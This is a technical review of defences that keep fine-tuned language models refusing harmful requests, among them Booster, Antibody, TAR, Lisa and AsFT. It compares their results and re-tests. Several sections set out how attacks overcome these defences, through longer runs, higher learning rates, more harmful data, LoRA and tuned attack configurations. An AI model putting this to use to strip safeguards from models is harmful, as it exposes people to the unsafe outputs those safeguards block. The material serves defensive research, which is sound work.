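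Because Vaccine perturbs activations and Booster simulates a weight change, a provider can use both in the same training step. When Huang and colleagues used only 500 refusals for alignment, adding Vaccine lowered Booster's harmful score from 26.6 to 23.8 in the default attack. Akram and colleagues tested the combination on ten harmful prompts after an attack with entirely harmful data. The Booster model refused 50% of the prompts and the combined model refused 20%. But a second run of the combined model with identical settings refused 40%, so the experiment doesn't show whether Booster works better alone or with Vaccine.

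### Settings that make the defence backfire

If the first-order formula were the whole story, λ and α would matter only through their product. Harmful scores from the default attack on SST2 show otherwise:

| λ | α | λ × α | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 31.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 25.6 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 2 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 72.4 |
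| 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 23.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 78.0 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 77.2 |

When the product of λ and the step size is 5, the harmful score is 23.4 for a short step and 78.0 for a long one. Raising the step size from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the score from 8.3 to 72.4, while raising λ fourfold at the short step does not worsen it. Huang and colleagues suggest that large steps make training unstable and no longer resemble a real harmful update. Overshooting, as in the two-weight example, would cause the second problem. They suggest that when λ is large, the penalty outweighs the alignment loss, so the model never learns to refuse properly.

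The bad settings are about 40 points worse than no defence. The failure is hard to detect from SST2 accuracy, which was 92.7% at α = 0.5 and 93.6% at λ = 100, so a provider would have to attack its own model to find it. Huang and colleagues also note that the best settings differ between customer tasks, while the provider has to choose one pair before any customer arrives. They used the same pair for all their main results.

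The defence also weakens sharply when it has too few harmful examples. With 50 examples the harmful score was 5.1, and with 100 it was 2.3, about as good as with 5,000. With 20 it was 54.0, and with 5 it was 65.9. Huang and colleagues explain that so few examples cannot approximate the attacker's gradient. But a useless penalty should leave the model near the undefended score of about 33, and these models did much worse. They may have memorised the few harmful answers. A model that already produces an answer with near certainty has almost no gradient on it, so memorising satisfies the penalty as well as resisting does.

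Booster reached its lower harmful score with only 50 harmful examples, but that run also had 5,000 refusals. When Nguyen and colleagues cut both the harmful set and the refusal set to 1,000 examples, Booster's average harmful score over three tasks rose from 13.1 to 39.3. That test, which used 20% harmful data, doesn't show which set mattered more, but Booster probably needs plenty of refusals to reach the lower score with so few harmful examples.

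### Antibody's version of the penalty

Antibody, by Nguyen and colleagues, starts from flatness instead of a simulated attack. It defines sharpness as the most that the harmful loss can fall within a radius ρ. The goal is the model with the lowest alignment loss among those with the least sharp harmful loss. Finding the largest decrease exactly is impractical, so Antibody estimates it with one normalised downhill step of length ρ = 0.1. This estimate is the same quantity as the bracket in Booster's objective.

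The methods differ in how they weight it. At each training step, Antibody looks for the update closest to the alignment gradient that still reduces sharpness by a required amount. Let a be the alignment gradient and s the gradient of the sharpness. The solution is to use a + λₜs, with

λₜ = max{ 0, ξ − (s · a) / ‖s‖² }

for the required reduction that Nguyen and colleagues chose, which is proportional to ξ‖s‖². They set ξ to 5. If the two gradients are at right angles, s · a is zero and λₜ is 5, which is Booster's default. If the alignment step already reduces sharpness, λₜ falls, and can reach zero. If learning to refuse would increase sharpness, λₜ rises above 5. Holding λₜ constant gives back Booster's update.

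Evidence for the adaptive weight is mixed. Adding it to Booster lowered the harmful score on AGNEWS from 15.9 to 9.0, and Nguyen and colleagues report that it helped consistently across tasks. But in a separate test of Antibody's components on GSM8K, alignment with the adaptive penalty alone had a harmful score of 13.0, worse than the 9.1 they measured for Booster with its constant weight. Antibody's much lower final scores also depend on a second defence, which reweights the customer's samples during fine-tuning.

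Antibody's alignment stage has one more term, which trains the model to give a generic refusal after the simulated harmful step, without differentiating through that step. The sharpness penalty makes harmful answers harder to learn, while this term keeps refusals likely after some harmful learning. Adding the term to Booster lowered the harmful score on GSM8K from 9.1 to 5.3 with 1,000 fine-tuning samples, but did not help with 2,000 or more. Its main purpose is to support the later reweighting of samples.

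### Are the harmful gradients really smaller?

Nguyen and colleagues checked the mechanism by measuring the size of the gradient for individual samples before fine-tuning on customer data had changed the model. After Antibody's alignment stage, harmful samples had clearly smaller gradients than after ordinary refusal training. Their gradients were also smaller than those of benign samples, whereas after ordinary training they were large relative to the benign ones. The penalty therefore has the effect that the first-order formula predicts, at least at the start of fine-tuning.

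How much this slows an attack depends on the optimiser. In plain gradient descent, a smaller gradient shortens each step and also reduces how much the loss falls per unit of distance, so halving the gradient cuts the drop in loss to a quarter. Both groups fine-tune with AdamW, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. If all the data is harmful, this largely restores the step length, and halving the gradient only halves the drop. In a mixed dataset, the benign gradients also affect the amount AdamW divides by, so harmful samples with smaller gradients contribute less to each update. The size of the harmful gradients relative to the benign ones is therefore what matters for a fine-tuning service, and the protection should weaken as the share of benign data falls.

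Nguyen and colleagues go further and treat the harmful gradients as negligible at the start. Each update then comes almost entirely from benign samples, which should barely affect harmful prompts if the two kinds of text are different enough. That is plausible for film reviews but less so for open-ended instructions. They also acknowledge that small harmful gradients can add up over many updates. In their conference slides, they describe the aim of the alignment stage as a model that needs more training steps to become harmful, which would delay an attack rather than prevent it. *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Booster's first author, later called defences of this type fragile because a few fine-tuning steps could still teach the model harmful knowledge.

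### Height and slope

Booster slows the fall in harmful loss during an attack without raising that loss much beforehand. The harmful loss of Llama2-7B was 1.58 before alignment. Ordinary refusal training raised it to 3.92, while Booster raised it only to 1.74. Both models had learned the refusals, with alignment losses of 0.013 and 0.019 respectively.

During fine-tuning with 10% harmful data, the ordinary model's loss on harmful answers started high and fell steeply. Booster's started low and fell slowly, and after 2,000 steps it was well above the ordinary model's. The same happened on harmful text outside the fine-tuning data. Since the ordinary model's loss went lower than Booster's, Booster's loss did not fall slowly just because it had no room to fall. The ordinary model's higher starting loss did not protect it for even one default fine-tuning run.

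In a talk, Booster's first author, Tiansheng Huang, contrasted this with the curve he had hoped for, in which harmful loss starts high and stays high. Huang and colleagues conjecture that the penalty changes how learning to refuse affects the harmful loss. The update rule suggests a more specific reason. Where the harmful loss curves upward along the gradient, as in a bowl, the slope gets gentler towards the bottom, so penalizing the slope pushes the loss down. Learning to refuse raises the harmful loss, and the penalty partly cancels that increase. Antibody's definition of sharpness has the same problem, because sharpness is zero when the harmful loss is at its minimum. Antibody relies on the alignment loss to prevent this, but Booster's measurements show that the harmful loss can remain close to its starting value.

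A model can have a low loss on harmful answers and still refuse reliably, because the loss is usually averaged over all the tokens of an answer, while a refusal can depend on the first few. Suppose a harmful answer has 100 tokens, and the model gives the first token a probability of one in a million (a loss of 13.8) and the other 99 an average loss of 1.6. The average loss is then 1.72, almost the same as Booster's 1.74, but the model would hardly ever begin that answer. The average doesn't show how Booster's loss is spread over the tokens, but since it rose by only 0.16, the model is unlikely to have become much worse at harmful text as a whole.

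Booster therefore seems to make the model's tendency to refuse slower to undo, without removing its ability to produce harmful answers. If it worked by erasing that ability, the loss on harmful answers should have risen more. If an attack gets past the opening of a refusal, for example through the wording of a prompt, the rest of the answer might be about as accessible as it was before alignment. Ordinary refusal training makes harmful answers much less likely under the same measure, but fine-tuning reverses this quickly. The ordinary model also served customers less well, with 81.5% accuracy after fine-tuning on clean SST2 data, compared with 92.9% for Booster's. Huang and colleagues suspect that the ordinary model had overfitted to refusing and sometimes refused harmless questions.

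Training a model to keep its harmful loss high is possible but harder. TAR, developed at about the same time as Booster, tries to keep the loss high after simulated attacks. Huang and colleagues tried a similar objective before settling on Booster's, but the harmful loss exploded and the model answered every prompt by repeating a single word. Penalising the drop in harmful loss avoids this, because raising the loss by the same amount before and after the step doesn't reduce the penalty. For the same reason, the penalty doesn't push the model to forget anything.

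## Can one simulated step stand in for a long attack?

Booster and Antibody each simulate a single step of training on harmful answers, but the default attack in the Booster experiments takes about 2,000 steps. Both methods assume that if one harmful step achieves little, many steps will achieve little too.

One simulated step could stand in for a long attack if the harmful loss were convex, because its slope would only get gentler on the way down. Moving the weights a distance D could then lower the loss by at most D times the length of the starting gradient. But if the loss is high and nearly flat around the starting weights and much lower at other weights within the attack's reach, the slope must steepen somewhere in between, and one step from the start gives no information about where.

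### A plateau in numbers

An invented example, not a measurement, shows how much this matters. Let x stand for how far an attack has moved the model, and let the harmful loss be

h(x) = 4 / (1 + e^(x−5))

The loss is almost 4 at x = 0, falls to 2 at x = 5 and approaches zero beyond that. The slope is very gentle at x = 0 and steepest at x = 5. The table compares a model at x = 0 with one at x = 4, close to the steepest point.

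| Starting point | Drop in loss from one step of 0.1 | Steps to x = 5, gradient descent at rate 0.1 | Steps to x = 5, fixed steps of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.003 | about 400 | 50 |
| x = 4 | 0.08 | 11 | 10 |

Measured by a single step, the model at x = 0 is almost thirty times as resistant. Gradient descent from x = 0 takes far longer but still reaches a low loss. After 200 steps the loss has fallen only from 3.97 to 3.94, so the defence would look nearly perfect if the evaluation stopped then. But the loss is about 2 by step 400 and below 0.3 by step 450. With a learning rate of 1 instead of 0.1, the loss reaches about 2 in about 40 steps.

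Optimisers that rescale gradients, such as AdamW, shorten the delay. In the extreme case, every step has the same length however gentle the slope, so the number of steps is proportional to the distance. The attack then needs 50 steps from x = 0 and 10 from x = 4. Against such an optimiser, the delay depends on the plateau's width and hardly at all on its flatness. Penalising the effect of one short step does not directly widen the plateau.

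When a customer's data mixes harmful and benign examples, some of the delay returns because the benign gradients limit this rescaling. If these gradients push x back and forth with a size of about 1 and average out to zero, the harmful part of each step shrinks to 0.1 times the slope, and the attack again needs roughly 400 steps. An attacker who has the weights and trains only on harmful answers avoids this delay.

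### What a bound on the attack requires

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the Antibody group, derives limits on how fast gradient descent can lower the harmful loss. It assumes the loss curves upward in every direction, with curvatures between σ_min and σ_max. The ratio κ = σ_max/σ_min is the condition number, which was 100 in the earlier two-weight example. When κ is large, a learning rate small enough to be stable in the steepest direction makes slow progress along the flattest one.

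Let the gap be the distance between the current harmful loss and its minimum. For a small learning rate η, the gap after t + 1 steps is at least

(1 − 1/κ)^(t+1) × starting gap − (η/2)(1 − σ_min η/2) × Σ (1 − 1/κ)^(t−i) ‖∇h(θ_i)‖²

where θ_i is the model after i steps and the sum runs from i = 1 to t. A large condition number keeps the first term high. It is not enough by itself, because large gradients can still make the second term large, and earlier work that relied on the condition number alone had missed this.

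The sum covers every step of the attack, so the guarantee needs small gradients along the whole path. The accompanying method, BECON, trains for this with a plateau term that simulates one normalised harmful step from the released weights, as Booster and Antibody do. This term directly controls gradients only near the start of the path, and its effect on later steps is an extrapolation. BECON also adds a term that spreads the curvatures further apart.

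The convexity assumption is also hard to reconcile with a high plateau, because it implies that half the squared gradient is at least σ_min times the gap. At x = 0 in the invented example, the gradient is about 0.027 and the gap about 4, which would require σ_min to be below 0.0001. The example actually curves downward there, so the theorem does not apply to it. Nguyen and colleagues argue separately that small harmful gradients do not necessarily mean that a model is close to the harmful optimum, and they report that BECON resists attacks with purely harmful data as well as mixed data. Evidence that BECON resists long attacks has to come from those experiments, because the theorem does not describe a plateau that ends in a steep drop.

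### Longer runs, more harmful data, larger steps

In the Booster experiments, Huang and colleagues tested attack length by fine-tuning Llama2-7B on 500 to 2,500 SST2 samples, always with 10% harmful data. Each run made 20 passes over the data in batches of 10, so it took twice as many steps as there were samples. The table gives harmful scores.

| Samples | Steps | Ordinary refusal training | RepNoise | Vaccine | Booster |
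|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 13.6 | 13.3 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| 1,500 | 3,000 | 63.9 | 58.2 | 53.6 | 20.1 |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 74.0 | 68.6 | 66.7 | 33.6 |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 75.3 | 73.1 | 73.8 | 50.9 |

Booster's score at 2,000 samples almost equals the ordinary model's at 1,000, so on this task an attack must be roughly twice as long to do the same damage to Booster. The delay was shorter on GSM8K, where Booster's score rose from 3.6 at 500 samples to 38.5 at 2,000, while the ordinary model had reached 41.6 at 1,500. Vaccine, which simulates no harmful step, did slightly better than Booster, scoring 36.9 at 2,000.

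Booster also weakens when the number of samples stays at 1,000 but the harmful share rises. On SST2, its harmful score went from 4.8 with 5% harmful data to 14.2 with 15% and 25.5 with 20%. The ordinary model scored 21.9 at 5% and 33.7 at 10%, so it would reach 25.5 at about 6 or 7%. By this measure, an attacker needs about three times as much harmful data to reach the same score against Booster.

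The two experiments can be compared at 200 harmful examples, since one run used 1,000 samples that were 20% harmful and another used 2,000 that were 10% harmful. The model saw each harmful example 20 times in both runs. Booster scored 25.5 in the shorter run and 33.6 in the longer one, while the ordinary model scored 61.7 and 74.0. The additional benign data did not dilute the attack, probably because AdamW keeps step lengths fairly steady, so twice as many steps move the weights further. Booster's gap is not large, however, given that its two runs at the default settings differed by 4 points.

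In *Antibody*, Nguyen and colleagues report the same decline in Booster's protection on GSM8K with 20% harmful data. The harmful score was 1.6 at 500 samples, 9.1 at 1,000, 31.8 at 1,500 and 44.5 at 2,500. The sharp rise after 1,000 samples resembles the edge of a flat region of the loss, although harmful scores can jump even when the loss changes smoothly.

They also varied the number of epochs and the learning rate while keeping the number of samples fixed. From 10 to 100 epochs, Booster's harmful score rose substantially, while Antibody's stayed below 10. Booster failed soon after the learning rate rose above the default of 10⁻⁵, while Antibody's score began to climb steeply only around 10⁻⁴. Part of Antibody's advantage may come from its reweighting of samples during fine-tuning, which an attacker with the weights would leave out.

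A learning rate of 10⁻⁴ is high for these attacks, but both groups trained the refusals at 5 × 10⁻⁴, fifty times the rate of the default attack. Antibody's limit may be acceptable for a fine-tuning service, because the provider can cap the learning rate its customers use. With open weights, the attacker chooses the rate, and a defence that has passed only the default test has been tested at a much lower rate than the one used to train it.

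### Simulating many steps

Researchers ran into a similar problem with image classifiers. An adversarial image contains a small change, often invisible to people, that causes a classifier to mislabel it. Training on such images makes a classifier more robust, and the fastest way to generate them is to take one gradient step on the pixels. Classifiers trained on single-step images often resisted single-step attacks but failed against attacks that took several smaller steps. In some cases, training had distorted the loss near the training images so that a single gradient was a poor guide to which changes would fool the classifier. Multi-step training usually held up better but took several times as much computation, though researchers later found ways to make single-step training more reliable. An attack on an image also has to stay within a small radius, whereas fine-tuning can move the weights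 as far as the attacker likes.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, apply multi-step adversarial training to the weights. Their method, TAR, draws on meta-learning, which trains a model for how it will behave after further training. Meta-learning normally looks for weights from which a few steps are enough to learn a new task. TAR looks for weights from which many steps still fail. It minimises

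λ_TR × average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

where attack(θ) is the model after a simulated fine-tuning attack, L_TR is low if the safeguard has survived, and L_retain preserves ordinary abilities by keeping both the predictions and the internal activations on harmless text close to what they were.

TAR starts from a model that already has a safeguard. For each update, it copies the weights, fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps on hazardous text, and computes the gradient of L_TR at points along the way. It adds up these gradients and applies them to the original weights, together with the gradient of the retain loss. Like Booster, it treats the displacement caused by the attack as fixed, which avoids differentiating through the 64 training steps.

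The choice of L_TR was critical. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximise the attacker's usual loss, training made that loss explode in the first few simulated steps but left it low at later ones. Even with 64 simulated steps, training can therefore find a defence that works only at the start. For hazardous knowledge, they switched to maximising the entropy of the model's predictions, which is highest when every next token is equally likely. Entropy can't grow without limit, and it eventually stayed high throughout the simulated attack.

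TAR takes much more computation than Booster. If TAR checks the safeguard at every fourth step of a 64-step attack, one update needs about 80 gradient computations, compared with Booster's three. Tamirisa and colleagues made 750 such updates to protect an 8-billion-parameter model, using eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. They say the computation required is an obstacle to protecting larger models.

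### What the longer simulation bought

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives average accuracy on the WMDP questions. Random guessing would score 25%, and lower accuracy is better for the defender. RMU is the unlearning method that Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP.

| Removed knowledge | No defence | RMU after attack | TAR before attack | TAR after attack |
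|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

The attacks restored most of what RMU had removed, but much less of what TAR had removed. The simulated attacks in TAR's training account for most of the difference. With TAR's initial safeguard alone, the attacks raised biosecurity accuracy from 27.3% to 61.6%.

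Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of TAR with 8, 16, 32 and 64 simulated steps and attacked each for 1,000 steps. With more simulated steps, the harmful loss stayed higher and took longer to drop. This is direct evidence against substituting one step for many, at least for removed knowledge. But the simulation need not be as long as the attack, since training against 64 steps gave consistent protection for about 500 attack steps.

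Protection carried over less well to attacks of a different kind. One type of attack missing from the simulated set raised biosecurity accuracy to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version to the training, accuracy under the 500-step version fell to 29.7%. TAR was also less reliable against some learning rates outside its training range and against methods such as LoRA that train few parameters. A defender therefore has to anticipate the kind of attack as well as its length.

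TAR lowered accuracy on general knowledge questions by 10.6 points on average across the three versions. In the biosecurity version, a weaker setting of λ_TR raised general accuracy from 54.7% to 62.5%, but it also raised accuracy on the hazardous questions after attack from 35.2% to 39.9%. Harmless fine-tuning still worked. For example, training on economics texts raised economics accuracy by 5 points without restoring much hazardous knowledge. When TAR withstood an attack, however, the attacked model usually lost general ability too. Tamirisa and colleagues consider that the attacker's problem, but note that an honest user whose data happens to contain some of the restricted material would suffer the same loss.

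TAR's gain was much smaller for refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% for the original model. TAR also lowered the score for conversational ability from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. For refusals, L_TR rewards the model for preferring to refuse rather than comply after the simulated attack, which doesn't necessarily flatten the attacker's loss. This version also had only 100 updates. Either difference could explain the weaker result, so it doesn't show that multi-step simulation is unsuited to refusals.

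### Re-testing TAR and RepNoise

RepNoise pushes the activations that harmful text produces towards random noise, so that they contain less information that later training can use. *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced the method, reports successful defences under many settings but also some failures. One pass over 10,000 harmful samples at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ defeated the defence, as did two passes at 8 × 10⁻⁵.

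RepNoise also depended heavily on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. With one seed it withstood three passes at 8 × 10⁻⁵, but with another it failed after one. The main results come from only one seed. A developer who used RepNoise might therefore release a model far weaker than the published one without deliberately changing any setting.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined defences of this kind in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and cautioned against relying on them too heavily in their current state. They found that TAR's resistance to a 1,000-step attack varied with the order of the attacker's data. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and traced it to a software fault. A data-loading tool had overridden their random seeds, so the test attacks had used only orderings already used in TAR's training. Once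 the fault was corrected, protection was consistent for 500 steps and variable after that.

The re-examination also showed that prompts could get past the first version of TAR's safeguard without any fine-tuning. This happened because the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities contained hazardous material, and the weakness disappeared once Tamirisa and colleagues cleaned the data and retrained. The accuracies in the TAR table come from the corrected models, so TAR's advantage over RMU at 500 steps still holds, but the original evidence for 1,000 steps does not.

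### Attacks that choose their own settings

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a common test for such defences. For every pairing of model and attack, they search over 40 configurations and keep the most harmful one that lowers the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. This limit excludes attacks that produce compliant but useless answers. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 on how fully it complies and how specific and convincing it is. Across 21 open models, including five with published defences, the most harmful attack on each model scored above 0.74.

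They also applied seven alignment-stage defences themselves to two versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, using the settings from the original papers. Booster's average score under malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' accuracy on the knowledge test to below 10%, and attacks still raised their harmfulness to at least 0.70.

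The TAR weights that Tamirisa and colleagues published did somewhat better, with a worst-case score 0.12 below the undefended model's. But the TAR model's accuracy on the knowledge test was only about 18% before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Most of this loss came from wrong answers, and some from answers in the wrong format. These tests concern refusals, where TAR showed only a modest gain in its own evaluation, so they do not overturn its results on hazardous knowledge.

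Default settings may put a defence at a disadvantage on a new model, and Booster can backfire with the wrong settings. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment with Booster and a second implementation of TAR. They tuned each defence against a weakened LoRA attack of at most 64 steps with 2% harmful data, then searched again for the best attack on the tuned model. Under the weakened attack, Booster cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

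The Qwen3-8B result shows that a one-step defence can work very well when the attack is short and most of the data is benign. The invented plateau also gave the longest delay under these conditions. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, both defences scored at least 0.82 on all three models, whether or not Hossain and colleagues had tuned them.

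## What can a provider do while fine-tuning a customer's model?

A provider applies Vaccine, Booster and TAR before a customer's data arrives. If it also runs the fine-tuning, it can intervene during the run, which adds work to every job. It can change the learning rate, the examples in each batch, how much each example counts, the loss, and the activations at which it computes the gradient. It can also correct the finished model before anyone uses it.

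The learning rate alone may matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on GSM8K with 10% harmful data at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, double the rate in the Booster experiments. The harmful score was 45.8 after ordinary refusal training and 42.3 with Booster. In the Booster experiments, the corresponding scores were 23.2 and 9.5 for the same task and share of harmful data. The two studies also used different settings for Booster, so the learning rate may not explain the whole difference. A provider can keep the rate low, but the model then learns the customer's task more slowly.

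### Giving suspicious examples less weight

Antibody, whose alignment stage flattens the harmful loss, has a second stage that reweights the customer's examples. For a prompt x with the customer's answer y, Nguyen and colleagues compute the score

r = log [ p(y | x; θ) / p(refusal | x; θ) ]

where the refusal is a generic one from a pool of 100. The score is high if the model finds the customer's answer more likely than a refusal, and low if it would rather refuse. A softmax then turns the scores in a batch into weights that add up to 1:

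wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ, which is set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Suppose a batch has three benign examples with a score of 2 and one harmful example with a score of −2. The harmful example would have 25% of the weight in ordinary training, but here it has only 0.6%.

The model being trained also computes the weights, so harmful learning can weaken the defence. If the model learns some harmful behaviour and the harmful example's score rises from −2 to 1, the example's weight rises to 11%, and the model then learns from it faster. The refusal term in Antibody's alignment stage is meant to prevent this by keeping the scores of harmful examples low. It trains the model to refuse even after a simulated harmful step.

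Nguyen and colleagues added the parts one at a time on GSM8K with 20% harmful data:

| Defence | Harmful score | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training and fine-tuning | 23.94 | 10.90 |
| + flatness term during alignment | 13.02 | 16.00 |
| + weighting during fine-tuning | 4.44 | 13.83 |
| + refusal term during alignment | 1.24 | 15.07 |

The flatness term accounts for 48% of the total reduction, the weighting for 38% and the refusal term for 14%, though these shares depend on the order in which the parts were added. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the weighting on a model with ordinary refusal training, so the ablation doesn't show how much the weighting depends on flatness. With a constant penalty like Booster's, the full method still scored 2.15, so the exact form of the flatness penalty matters little once the other parts are in place.

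The weights also worked on unfamiliar harmful data. When Nguyen and colleagues mixed in 100 examples from a different source, the harmful examples still scored lower than the benign ones, and the gap widened during training. But the score has two likely weaknesses. It adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens of an answer, so unless the implementation corrects for length, a long answer scores lower than a one-word answer such as "positive". Harmful examples would then be easier to pick out on SST2 than among open-ended instructions. The score also can't distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one that the model wrongly refuses. If a customer fine-tunes to correct over-refusal, the provider's training might therefore largely ignore the examples that matter most.

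### Rehearsing refusals

A provider can also keep training the model to refuse. *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) alternates between 100 steps of training on refusals and 900 on the customer's data. It does not use flatness, so it is a useful comparison for the methods that do.

Alternation by itself did little, because 900 steps moved the model too far for 100 steps to bring it back. Lisa therefore adds a proximal term to the loss,

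(ρ/2) ‖w − w_last‖²

where w_last is the model at the most recent switch and ρ is here the strength of the penalty. It penalises the distance travelled since that switch. The table gives averages for Llama2-7B on SST2 over five shares of harmful data from 0 to 30%.

| Fine-tuning method | Harmful score | SST2 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.28 | 95.32 |
| Alternation only | 46.12 | 95.18 |
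| Proximal term only | 32.46 | 87.02 |
| Lisa (both) | 39.58 | 94.75 |

The proximal term alone preserved safety best but lowered accuracy by 8 points, because it kept the model's weights near their starting point. Rehearsal lets the weights move further while still training the model on refusals.

Lisa's harmful scores look high partly because the aligned model wasn't very safe to begin with. Training only on refusals gave a score of 34.0, and only the row with the proximal term alone is lower. With 10% harmful data, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score to 51.6 and Lisa raised it to 40.2, so Lisa prevented about two thirds of the increase.

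In the Antibody experiments, which used 20% harmful data, Lisa's average harmful score over four tasks was 15.3, compared with 33.6 for ordinary training, 19.0 for Booster and 7.0 for Antibody. But on AlpacaEval, Lisa scored 11.4, much better than Antibody's 24.2. This result comes from a single run, but it makes sense if open-ended instructions weaken refusals even when they are harmless. Rehearsal counteracts the effects of both harmful and benign examples, whereas reweighting can only suppress the harmful ones.

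Lisa also works well on a model whose harmful loss Booster has already flattened. On GSM8K, the harmful score was 9.1 with Booster alone, 5.9 with Lisa alone and 1.3 with Booster followed by Lisa, almost the same as Antibody's 1.2. On Gemma-2-9B, the combination averaged 2.7 over three tasks and Antibody averaged 4.7, mainly because Antibody scored 11.3 on SST2. A provider could therefore get most of Antibody's protection from a flat harmful loss and ordinary rehearsal, without Antibody's weighting scheme.

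### Restricting the direction of the update

Lisa's proximal term penalizes movement equally in all directions. If safety is sensitive only to some directions, the provider could restrict movement in those and leave the model free to learn in the others. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the alignment direction as a guide, which is the aligned model's weights minus the same model's weights before alignment.

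Researchers measured how far they could move the weights in different directions before safety broke down. The table compares the alignment direction with the direction in which harmful fine-tuning moves the model.

| Model | Tolerated distance, alignment direction | Tolerated distance, harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
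| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues call this shape a narrow safety basin. It resembles the two-weight example, with a gentle slope one way and a steep one the other. The harmful direction is almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, so they penalise all movement perpendicular to the alignment direction. For a weight change ΔW, the training loss becomes

customer's task loss + λ ‖C⊥ ΔW‖²

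where C⊥ removes the part of ΔW that lies along the alignment direction. AsFT does not flatten any loss. It tries to keep the model out of the steep directions.

There is weaker evidence that perpendicular movement is dangerous in itself. The average cosine similarity between the harmful and alignment directions was 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. Both values correspond to angles within half a degree of 90, though Yang and colleagues see the difference as a sign that alignment has given the landscape a special structure. In a space with so many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to any given one, and earlier work had found that moderate random changes leave safety intact. So although some perpendicular directions are dangerous, most may be harmless.

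If the alignment direction is a single vector for each weight matrix, almost all of any update is perpendicular to it, so AsFT's penalty is close to a general limit on the size of the update. Two other results are consistent with this. Penalising movement along the alignment direction instead left harmful scores high at every penalty strength, as expected if little of the update lies in that direction. Yang and colleagues also tested a version for providers without the unaligned weights, which estimates the harmful direction from harmful data and steers updates away from it. Its harmful score, averaged over five dataset sizes, was 9.0, against 3.2 for AsFT and 14.8 for ordinary fine-tuning, so AsFT's broad penalty worked better than the targeted one. Comparing AsFT with a plain penalty on update size would show how much the alignment direction contributes.

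AsFT worked well in its own paper's tests. On Llama-2-7B-Chat with 10% harmful data, the average harmful score over four tasks was 6.9 with AsFT, 10.8 with Lisa and 35.5 with ordinary fine-tuning. AsFT also had the highest average accuracy. Penalty strengths from 0.1 to 10 all gave good results, and accuracy dropped only above 10. AsFT tolerated a wider range of learning rates than two defences that add safety examples to the data.

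Yang and colleagues also compared AsFT with Safe LoRA, which projects the update onto the alignment direction after training. On GSM8K, Safe LoRA lowered the harmful score from 56.0 to 36.0, while AsFT lowered it to 14.4. But when Wang and colleagues tested Safe LoRA on the same model and task, it had almost no effect (46.8 against 47.2). A method's results in one study are therefore a poor guide to how well it will work in a provider's own set-up.

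### Perturbing activations during the customer's training

In *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply perturbation during the customer's training run. They first looked at why harmless data weakens refusals. While they fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the harmful loss fell too. In many layers, the direction that improved the customer's task and the direction that made the model less safe had a cosine similarity above 0.3. That is a strong overlap for such large gradients, and it counts against the assumption in *Antibody* that benign updates barely affect harmful prompts, at least for open-ended instructions.

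Safety-aware probing (SAP) tries to remove the overlap from each step. Let s(w) be the alignment loss minus the harmful loss, so that a lower value means a safer model, and let c(w, v) be the customer's task loss when training adds a vector v to the activations. Each update runs as follows:

1. Compute d = ε∇s(w), a small weight change that would make the model less safe.
2. Starting from v = 0, take one gradient step on v to increase c(w + d, v) − c(w, v).
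3. Compute the gradient of the customer's loss with this v in place, and use it to update the original weights.

The second step looks for activations under which making the model less safe would also make it worse at the customer's task. The difference it increases is, to first order, ε ∇s · ∇c. A training step of size η along −∇c changes s by about −η ∇s · ∇c, so a larger difference makes the training step safer.

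SAP performs its steps in the same order as SAM, but it chooses its perturbation to change the gradient's direction rather than to find a flat region.

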